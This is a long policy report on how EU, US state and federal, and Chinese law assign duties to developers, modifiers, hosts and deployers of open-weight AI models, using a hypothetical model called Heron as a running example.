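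Modifiers covered by the test would have to register with the authorities and explain what they had changed and why. They would also have to show either that they had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had taken effective measures against it, such as adding new safeguards or keeping the model in a restricted environment. Modifiers could be exempt if the original developer had shown that the model was safe even without its safeguards.

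This test fits the risk much better than the one-third rule. It would cover someone who used ten training examples to remove a systemic-risk model's refusals, and splitting the work among several people would not exempt whoever removed them. A company that added a large amount of harmless text could still be covered because of its compute, but it could meet the requirements by showing that the risk had not risen.

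The weak point is the word "knowingly". The two-person firm might damage Heron's safeguards by accident and never find out. If only those who know about the damage have duties, a firm has a reason not to look. A regulator could require every modifier of a regulated model to run a short, standard test of refusals before publishing the modified model. The test would cost a small firm far less than a full safety assessment, but the requirement would bring many more people under regulation.

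Williams and colleagues do not recommend introducing the test straight away. They would begin with voluntary guidance for modifiers and original developers, include modification risks in any regulation of original developers, and monitor how much harm modified models cause. If those measures proved insufficient, governments could regulate some modifiers directly.

Lawmakers can also prohibit a particular use, whatever the modifier did to the model. The Digital Omnibus bans AI systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown, the ban also covers systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent such content, and providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban has no compute threshold. Because it covers AI systems, it might not apply to a file of weights alone, but it would apply to an app built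 on that file.

### Duties on original developers and hosts

Regulating original developers keeps the number of regulated companies small, and most of those companies have the money and staff to comply. Williams and colleagues list several duties that would reduce the risk from modification but warn that many are impractical for open models:

| Duty on the original developer | Closed model | Open model |
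|---|---|---|
| Test how modifications could raise the risk | Before and after release | Useful mainly before release |
| Leave a safety margin for likely modifications | Practical | Practical, but the margin must be larger |
| Tell modifiers which changes are risky | Practical | Practical |
| Vet people who want to modify the model | Practical | Only when they download from the developer |
| Monitor or limit fine-tuning | Practical, though some attacks go undetected | Impossible on other people's machines |
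| Cut off access after a harmful modification | Practical | Impossible once they have the weights |

The safety margin could be the most useful of these for an open model. Heron's developer could itself fine-tune the model for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and release the original only if the worst version was still acceptable. The developer would not need to predict every later change, but it would have to estimate what a well-equipped attacker could achieve. If the margin were too strict, developers might keep useful models closed to protect themselves against modifications nobody would make.

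Williams and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage hosts to adopt guidance for modifiers, but otherwise leave hosts' duties for further research. A host could ask everyone who uploads a derivative to name the base model, describe the changes and report the results of a refusal test. It could also run the test itself on the most popular uploads. Unlike a compute threshold, this would work for a chain of small changes, because the host would check each new version regardless of how much compute it used. This approach would not reach people who modify a model for their own use without uploading it.

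## What must deployers and product builders do with a model they did not make?

A company that fine-tunes Heron can become the provider of a high-risk AI system even if it does not become the provider of a new model. The one-third compute threshold applies only to models, while the EU AI Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for. A recruitment firm that ranks job applicants with Heron will therefore have much heavier duties than the company that trained Heron, although most of those duties do not apply until December 2027.

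### From model to system

Someone has to build software around Heron's weights before they can be used. The software might send the model a job description and a CV, then turn the reply into a score for a manager to read. EU law treats the finished product as an AI system. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, the provider of a system is whoever develops it and then supplies it to others or puts it into service under their own name, even if only for their own use. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A company that builds a tool and then uses it is both a provider and a deployer.

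The Act regulates systems by use because a system has an intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to assess. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and some uses in education. A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one.

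Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the transparency rules in Article 50. This exemption is separate from the one that spares Heron's developer some documentation, and it changes very little. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, shows the systems outside those three groups as unregulated anyway. An open-source spam filter would have hardly any duties even without the exemption, and publishing the code of a hiring tool does not exempt it.

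The new ban on making sexual images of people without their consent also covers open systems. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images. A provider whose system has another purpose breaks it only if the system can produce them "without requiring significant technical modification". If fine-tuning counts as significant modification, the provider of an open image system may not have to answer for versions that others have retrained.

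### What deployers must do

Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

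Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers must also assess, before first using the system, how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

A deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could be dangerous, it must stop and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 26 does not require a deployer to inform the developer of the model inside the system, so if ten companies built products on Heron and their customers all reported the same fault, Heron's developer might never hear about it.

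Article 50 covers many systems that are not high-risk. Providers of systems that talk to people directly must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. According to the law firm Steptoe, these duties generally apply from 2 August 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says that providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, but the other transparency duties were not deferred.

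If the clinics built their own messaging service around Heron Clinic, they are its provider and must already make sure that patients know a machine is answering. If they bought the service from a software company, that duty belongs to the company.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25, which the Commission publishes on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, makes a company the provider of an existing system if it does any of the following:

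- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. If the vendor's original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. The case is less clear if the retailer only extends the tool to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or adjusts the scoring through the vendor's own settings. The answer depends partly on which changes the vendor planned for, so a vendor that assesses a wide range in advance spares more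 of its customers the work of becoming providers.

A change of purpose can be just as hard to identify. Suppose a company gives all its staff a general chat assistant. HR staff use it to summarise CVs, and some start using it to compare candidates. CERRE considers it unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers.

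Guidance on which AI systems count as high-risk is still unsettled. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, note that the guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a provider of general-purpose AI may not be able to avoid the high-risk tier just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service, because its other materials also matter.

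Once a new provider takes over, the original one is no longer responsible for that particular system under the Act. It must still help the new provider by sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. But it has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which gives most providers of general-purpose systems a reason to specify this.

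### A recruiter builds on Heron

Suppose a recruitment firm downloads Heron, fine-tunes it on records of the people it has placed in jobs, and builds a tool that ranks applicants. Its staff review the ranking and send a shortlist to the employer. The firm has developed a high-risk system and put it into service for its own use, so it is both the provider and the deployer from the start. It does not become the provider through Article 25, which deals with changes to existing systems, because Heron's developer supplied only a model.

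| Duty once the high-risk rules apply | Who holds it | What the recruiter needs to know about Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks; test accuracy, robustness and security | Recruiter, as provider | Known weaknesses, past test results, how well safeguards survive fine-tuning |
| Use training and test data of adequate quality | Recruiter, as provider | Where the original data came from and how the developer filtered them |
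| Write technical documentation and instructions | Recruiter, as provider | Architecture, version, training methods and limitations |
| Build in logging and human oversight | Recruiter, as provider | Little, because these belong to the surrounding software |
| Run a quality management system, assess conformity, add the CE mark and register the system | Recruiter, as provider | Enough of the above to support its declaration |
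| Monitor the system and report serious incidents | Recruiter, in both roles | Faults that other users have found in Heron |
| Oversee its use, check input data and keep logs | Recruiter, as deployer | Little beyond what its own instructions should cover |
| Tell applicants about the system | Recruiter, as deployer | Nothing |
| Publish a summary of Heron's training data and have a copyright policy | Heron's developer | The recruiter can read the summary |

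If employers used the tool themselves, they would take on the deployer's duties. If the tool also interviewed applicants by chat, the recruiter would have to make sure the applicants knew they were talking to a machine, and that duty would apply now.

The recruiter can do the conformity assessment itself, because biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that may need an outside assessor. A small firm can also use a simplified form for its technical documentation and run a quality management system suited to its size. These concessions reduce the paperwork but do not provide the missing facts about Heron.

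The data requirement is the most difficult. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that meet quality criteria. The recruiter can check its own hiring records for errors and gaps. But if the requirement also covers the trillions of tokens used in Heron's earlier training, the recruiter has only the public summary from Heron's developer to rely on.

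The amended Act does help the recruiter check the tool for bias. To find out whether the tool treats ethnic groups differently, the recruiter may need information that data protection law normally restricts. Article 4a allows the recruiter to use this information if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The recruiter must protect the information and delete it after correcting the bias.

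### Does Heron's developer really owe nothing?

Heron's developer is exempt from giving documentation to companies that build on the model, but Article 25(4) may still require it to help those that provide high-risk systems. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. People who publish tools and components under an open-source licence are exempt, but this exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models.

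Read literally, this requires Heron's developer to have an agreement with a recruiter it may never have heard of. An open licence is a written document, but standard ones such as MIT provide the software "as is" and promise no help. Article 25 leaves unclear how the requirement fits with the developer's exemption from documentation, or what happens when someone simply downloads a file.

The Digital Omnibus added breaches of Article 25(4) to the offences that can lead to fines, and the wording places the duty on both parties. A recruiter might therefore be at risk of a fine, as well as the developer that ignored its emails. In June 2026, CERRE wrote that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain. It would be sensible to let developers meet the requirement with a standard public document, but the Commission would have to confirm that this is enough.

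### When the high-risk duties apply

The high-risk rules in Articles 8 to 27, including Articles 25 and 26, were mostly due to apply in August 2026. After the amendments, they apply from these dates:

| Type of system | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

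The official reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, they published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendments mainly provided more time and left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Waiting for standards makes sense for a recruiter that does not know how accurate its tool has to be, but it will not learn from them how Heron's developer chose the training data.

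If the recruiter puts its tool into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply until the recruiter makes a significant change to the tool's design. Replacing Heron with a different model would probably count as a significant change, though retraining on another year of placements might not. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave their systems unchanged, which could discourage improvements as well as risky changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

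### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, but it never took effect. The state first moved the law's start date from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law in court, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. LawFuel reports that a federal magistrate judge put enforcement on hold in April. The governor signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026.

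Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's case could still delay it. The law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. It drops the earlier duty on developers and deployers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination (Ropes & Gray, 2026). It also drops the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

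A developer must tell deployers about the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, limitations and categories of training data. It must also give them instructions for monitoring and human review. A deployer must notify people before using the tool on them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, as far as this is commercially reasonable. Both developers and deployers must keep records for three years.

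The law never mentions open models, but its definitions largely exempt their developers. The maker of a component is a developer only if it designed or promoted the component for such decisions, and not if someone built it into a tool without its knowledge. An earlier developer also drops out if an unrelated company modifies the tool and changes its intended use. For the recruiter, the results are quite different from those in the EU:

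| | EU, from 2 December 2027 | Colorado, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer, if it never promoted the model for hiring | Possibly a written agreement with the recruiter | No duties |
| Recruiter that builds the tool only for itself | Provider and deployer | Deployer only |
| Recruiter that supplies the tool to employers | Provider | Developer |
| Assessment before use | Required | Not required by this law |

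In Colorado, a company that builds a tool for internal use does not count as a developer. If a recruiter builds its own tool, then, nobody has to write down the tool's limitations, even though the recruiter's staff would benefit from reading them. The recruiter may lose this exclusion if sending shortlists to employers counts as "making the system available" to them rather than only passing on results.

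Colorado also excludes general chatbots, but only if nobody configures or markets them for important decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. A permissive licence contains no such policy, so a company offering a chat assistant based on Heron would have to add its own. Heron's developer could put the restriction in the licence instead, but might then lose the EU's exemption for open models.

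Most of the Colorado law would not apply to the clinics, because it largely exempts health-care providers covered by federal privacy rules. The clinics would still have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties. In discrimination cases under existing state law, courts must assign developers and deployers their respective shares of fault, and a developer is liable only for uses it intended, promoted or agreed to. Contracts generally can't shift that liability to the other party. These liability rules don't cover compensation for other kinds of harm.

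### Are deployers the right people to regulate?

The case for regulating deployers is that harm depends on context. Heron's developer does not know that the recruiter exists, let alone which jobs it fills or whom it has placed. If the recruiter mostly placed men in engineering jobs, the model could learn from its records to favor men, and no test of the original Heron would reveal this. The recruiter can also change the tool or stop using it.

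The recruiter has both the original and the fine-tuned weights and can compare them, so the usual objection that deployers cannot test what they cannot see is only partly true of open models. Suppose the recruiter prepares 1,000 pairs of CVs, identical except for a man's name on one and a woman's on the other. If the names made no difference, the man's CV would rank higher about 500 times, and chance alone would usually keep the result between 469 and 531. If the original Heron ranks the man's CV higher 510 times and the fine-tuned version does so 640 times, the hiring records are the likely cause. A customer of a closed model might not be able to make this comparison.

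An open model on the recruiter's own servers also stays the same until the recruiter changes it. In one of CERRE's examples, by contrast, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy.

But a test only finds problems that somebody thought to look for. The recruiter might check for bias by sex and miss bias against people with career gaps. It might also rely on a reading test that was part of Heron's training data, so a good score would mean very little. The developer could have warned it about both, with much less work than it would take hundreds of recruiters to investigate separately.

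Some risks are hard to see because they arise from the way systems interact. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and passes the score to others that advise on anaesthetic doses and monitor for complications. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The other systems then receive scores unlike those their own vendors tested them on, and their performance may get worse even though nobody has changed them. Only the hospital uses all the systems together, so it is the natural party to look for the problem, but it needs the vendors to explain what they have changed.

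AI agents also weaken the argument from context. An agent with access to a company's files might start sorting job applicants as part of a broader task, without anyone deciding to use it for recruitment. CERRE points out that Article 25 assumes somebody chose the new purpose. The company could still limit what the agent may do, but a rule triggered by a deliberate change of use might take effect too late.

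Deployers should answer for how a system treats applicants or patients, because they can measure it and act on the results, but not for facts that only the developer has. Colorado makes deployers responsible for that treatment but requires almost no disclosure from the developer of an open general-purpose model. The EU goes further by making the recruiter certify the whole system, yet it exempts Heron's developer from preparing the document that would help most. Requiring the developer to publish the model's known weaknesses and test results would add little work, since the developer should already have them and would not need to know who had downloaded the model.

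## How do American laws and bills treat open models?

No American statute in force requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat an open release as a way of deploying a model, and both cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training Heron took about 3% of that number, so its developer has no duties under either law.

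Suppose the same company now trains a much larger model, Heron Max, which uses 200 billion parameters for each of 100 trillion training tokens:

*6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP*

This makes Heron Max a frontier model in both states, and the company plans to publish the weights.

### What SB 53 requires

The company must put a transparency report on its website by the day it releases Heron Max. If its revenue in the previous year was $500 million or less, the report only has to give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. It does not have to include a risk assessment, even if Heron Max is one of the world's most capable open models.

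A company with higher revenue has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers how it tests for dangerous capabilities and how it decides, before deployment, whether its precautions are adequate. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation.

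SB 53 does not set a safety standard for the model. The company could decide that training Heron Max to refuse dangerous requests was enough of a precaution, even though others could remove the refusals, and the law would not require it to test a fine-tuned version. But the company must follow its own framework. If that framework commits it to testing a copy fine-tuned for harm before any open release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, skipping the test would break the law.

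The law makes one clear distinction between open and closed weights. The framework must explain how the company protects *unreleased* weights from theft and tampering, so this duty ends when the company publishes them.

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. As under the EU rules, the developer of an open model will mostly have to hear of incidents from others. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, which helps if a host or deployer notices the problem first.

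### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. After the March 2026 amendments, its main duties closely follow California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

The amendments removed the provision that mattered most to open models, which would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The provision did not mention open weights, but a developer that could neither monitor its users nor withdraw the model would have found it harder to show that the risk was reasonable. New York now relies on disclosure, as California does.

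Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### California's exception for modifiable software

California has dealt with open software more directly in its Digital Age Assurance Act, a 2025 law unrelated to frontier AI. The act requires the provider of an operating system to ask for a user's age or birth date at account setup. The system must then tell apps which age range the user is in. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) explains that this suits Apple's iOS or Microsoft's Windows, where one company controls the product and the accounts. But volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, a free operating system, and some versions have no central accounts. The law also seemed to cover people who had only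 contributed code to somebody else's system.

After open-source groups objected, legislators revised the law to apply to complete consumer products but not their components. The term "operating system provider" no longer includes anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach in its age legislation.

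Slater argues that duties should match what each party knows and controls, not that open projects should be exempt from regulation in general. The exception meets that test because Apple and Microsoft can still do the age checks for most people, while a volunteer who publishes a version of Linux cannot.

The same exception would work badly in SB 53. Any frontier developer could escape the law by publishing its weights under a permissive licence, so the releases that nobody can reverse would have the fewest rules. SB 53 also has less need of an exception than the age law. Without the exception, the age law would have required volunteers to build and run a system they did not have, whereas SB 53 mostly requires steps a developer can take before release, when it still has full control.

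### Three federal proposals

Three main frontier AI proposals are before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

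| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Status on 4 December 2026 | Revised version of a July bill | Bill announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for bigger companies (July text) | The most advanced models | Frontier models |
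| Who evaluates | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Approval before release | Not required | Required | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

**The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive of the three, according to Hashim and colleagues, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Six representatives from both parties introduced the first version on 23 July, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. Trahan has since revised it without its original Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, so some details may have changed.

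The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) sorts companies partly by what they spend. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. This spending test, like the one in New York's original law, fits open developers better than California's revenue test. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June, would have exempted more developers with low sales. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that a company with revenue of $50 million or less would not have counted as a frontier developer under that draft.

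Under the July text, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The text gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. If the company first offered Heron Max as a service and then published the weights in June, it would probably have to report twice.

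Large developers would also need an annual outside audit of whether they followed their own safety framework. Very large ones would need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough and to report at least every six months. It would base that judgement on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A bad report in the second year could lead to new safeguards for a hosted model, but a report on Heron Max could change what people downloaded only if it arrived before release.

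The Commerce Department could raise the bill's compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. A small, distilled model would therefore stay outside the law even if it proved dangerous, unless Congress changed the thresholds.

The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and each renewal would need a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

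Such an order could stop the company from publishing Heron Max, but the time limits suit hosted models much better. If an order against a hosted model lapses by mistake, the Secretary can issue another and the company can switch the model off again, whereas a one-day lapse in an order against publishing weights lets the company upload them before a new order can stop it. Keeping the weights private for two years would take a provisional order, a final order and seven renewals. The Secretary might also struggle to show that a risk is imminent when it depends on what an unknown modifier may do later.

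**The MONITOR Act** would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff's office said in a news release, carried by Targeted News Service, that the bill targets the most advanced and most dangerous AI development.

Advance approval is the control best suited to open weights because the regulator decides before release, when its decision can still make a difference. But its effectiveness would depend largely on what the approval covered. Suppose the regulator approved Heron Max as a hosted service in March, partly because the company monitored its users. If the approval covered the model however it was released, the company could publish the weights in June without another review, although the monitoring would no longer protect anyone. Requiring a separate approval for open release would prevent this.

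**The SAFE AI Act** would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally, and would make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the act would require safety frameworks and incident reporting, and introduce civil penalties.

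Evaluators with access to the weights could fine-tune Heron Max to test what a determined modifier could do with it. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow. The company could follow such a limit in its own work, but if it published the weights, other people could keep training the model.

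Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, although its emergency powers would start almost immediately. If open models stay about four months behind closed ones, people will by then be able to download models about as capable as the best closed models of 14 months from now. The new rules would not affect any weights published before then.

An order or a refusal under any of the three would come too late to stop the use of copies people already had. The July version of FRONTIER also directs its emergency orders at developers, so a host could keep offering a suspended model unless the government had some other power to stop it.

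### Approval without a statute, and the White House accord

The federal government has already influenced model releases without any of these laws. In mid-2026, OpenAI showed officials its plans for a new model and, at their request, began with a limited preview for a small group of partners. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration then gave OpenAI the "green light" in July for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as a way to write this practice into law.

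A similar preview would be more valuable for Heron Max, because officials could ask for changes before the weights were released. Z.ai did something similar with its security partners before publishing GLM-5.3. But a Chinese developer can simply publish, since it lacks an American company's reasons to stay on good terms with the US government.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) lists six companies that have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January.

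These commitments apply equally whether a company publishes its weights or keeps them private. Several of the six publish open models, and an auditor could examine how they decide to release one. The new standards could be even more useful if they required testing a maliciously fine-tuned version before any open release. The six do not include Amazon, which makes Ergo, or any Chinese developer.

### What export controls can do

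On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) uses the episode to introduce the harder case of open-weight models, which the developer cannot switch off. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk if the government applies them at the right points.

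One such point is before publication. If Heron Max needed an export licence, the company could not put the weights on a public website, because foreigners could download them. It could check nationality and let only Americans download them, but the model would no longer be open in any ordinary sense. The company would probably also lose the EU's open-source exemption, because it would be discriminating by country. A single American user could still post a copy elsewhere.

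Export controls can do little once a model's weights are published, and American export rules generally exclude technology and software that the public can already get without restriction. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 followed this principle. It would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it did not cover published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

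An American export rule can limit the supply of American chips used to train future Chinese models, which may delay a future Kimi or GLM or make it weaker. But it cannot stop people from downloading Chinese models, and it won't affect those that Moonshot and Z.ai have already published.

### What a ban would involve

A ban could apply to American developers, to foreign models or to both. One bill from autumn 2025 came close to a ban on American developers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that it would have prohibited the deployment of a covered model, including its open-source release, unless the developer took part in a federal evaluation programme. The developer would also have had to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Such a conditional ban is easy to enforce against a large American company because the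 government can identify and fine it. By itself, it would leave people in the United States free to use Chinese models.

To ban open models from foreign adversaries, the government would have to act against American hosts and users, for example by ordering hosting sites to remove the files and forbidding companies to build products on them. The Commerce Department can prohibit dealings in technology from foreign adversaries, and it used this power in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. But the power comes from an emergency law that does not let the president restrict imports of "informational materials". Federal courts relied partly on this exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. Whether a file of model weights counts as informational material is unsettled, so a lasting ban might need a new act of Congress.

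The ban would be harder to apply to derivatives than to the original files. If Heron were Chinese, the government would have to decide whether the ban covered Heron Clinic, a merged model that was one-tenth Heron, or an American model trained on Heron's answers. It would also need a way to recognise such models. Casper and colleagues list tracing a model's ancestry at scale as an open problem, and someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could rename it and fine-tune it a little.

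Like duties on deployers, a ban would do more to prevent accidents at legitimate businesses than to prevent deliberate misuse. It could also ease worries about surveillance and commercial dependence on China, but it would be expensive for American developers, who use Chinese models for much of their work. Hedlin's objection that the same models would keep spreading in other countries also applies here, because attackers abroad could still reach American computers.

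### Are weights protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, especially through rules that require people to get permission before they publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends designing any licensing system as though they might be.

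The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s, the government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, partly because they gave officials too much discretion. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide. In 2000, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

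A third court was more cautious in 2001. It accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was speech but still upheld an order against posting the program online. The order targeted what the program did when run, and judges give the government more room to regulate what code does than the ideas it expresses.

Weights fit this last case best. Researchers publish, study and learn from them, which counts in favour of protection. But nobody can read an argument in a trillion numbers, and a training process produced those numbers, not an author. A court could accept that publishing weights has some expressive value and still uphold a narrow rule against releasing a model that gave real help with biological weapons. The government would have a much harder time defending a ban on all open weights, because it would cover thousands of harmless models.

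The procedure matters as well. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves if they wanted to stop a film, and allow a prompt ruling by a judge. The emergency orders in the July version of FRONTIER meet some of these conditions. They expire, and the Commerce Secretary has to justify them at a hearing, but the developer has to start the court case. The MONITOR Act's approvals would face the same test if courts treated weights as speech. Without a firm deadline, officials could block a release by not answering.

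The First Amendment would apply differently to a ban on Chinese models. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, could not use them to challenge a ban. Americans, however, have some right to receive material from abroad. In 1965, the Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from other countries. An American researcher who wanted to study Kimi K3.1 Pro could therefore bring a First Amendment claim against the ban.

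## How does China divide responsibility for the open models it produces?

China's main rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public, so a company that only publishes a model's weights probably falls outside them. Anyone in China who builds a public chatbot on those weights must follow the rules instead. Most of what Chinese authorities ask of open-model developers is voluntary, although since September 2026 the courts have had guidance on when such a developer should not be held liable.

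### The Interim Measures

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and are binding. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They do not cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

Özcan and colleagues describe the Measures as applying to open and closed models alike, and as mainly about content, intellectual property and users' rights. This is true of services, since a chatbot's provider has the same duties whether the model is open or closed. But suppose Heron's developer is a Chinese company that only uploads the weights. People run the model on their own machines, so the developer generates nothing for them and, on the most natural reading, is not a service provider. A regulator could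 argue that a public download is a service, but the developer could not carry out many of a provider's duties, such as stopping illegal output.

Few leading Chinese developers are in that position, because they usually also run their own services. Moonshot has duties for its own Kimi K3.1 Pro service, but not for the chatbots other people build on the model.

Suppose a second company builds a chatbot on Heron for the Chinese public. The company is legally responsible for the chatbot's content and must handle complaints and act when it finds illegal output. If the chatbot could influence public opinion, the company also needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm. If the company fine-tunes Heron, it must use data and a base model from lawful sources.

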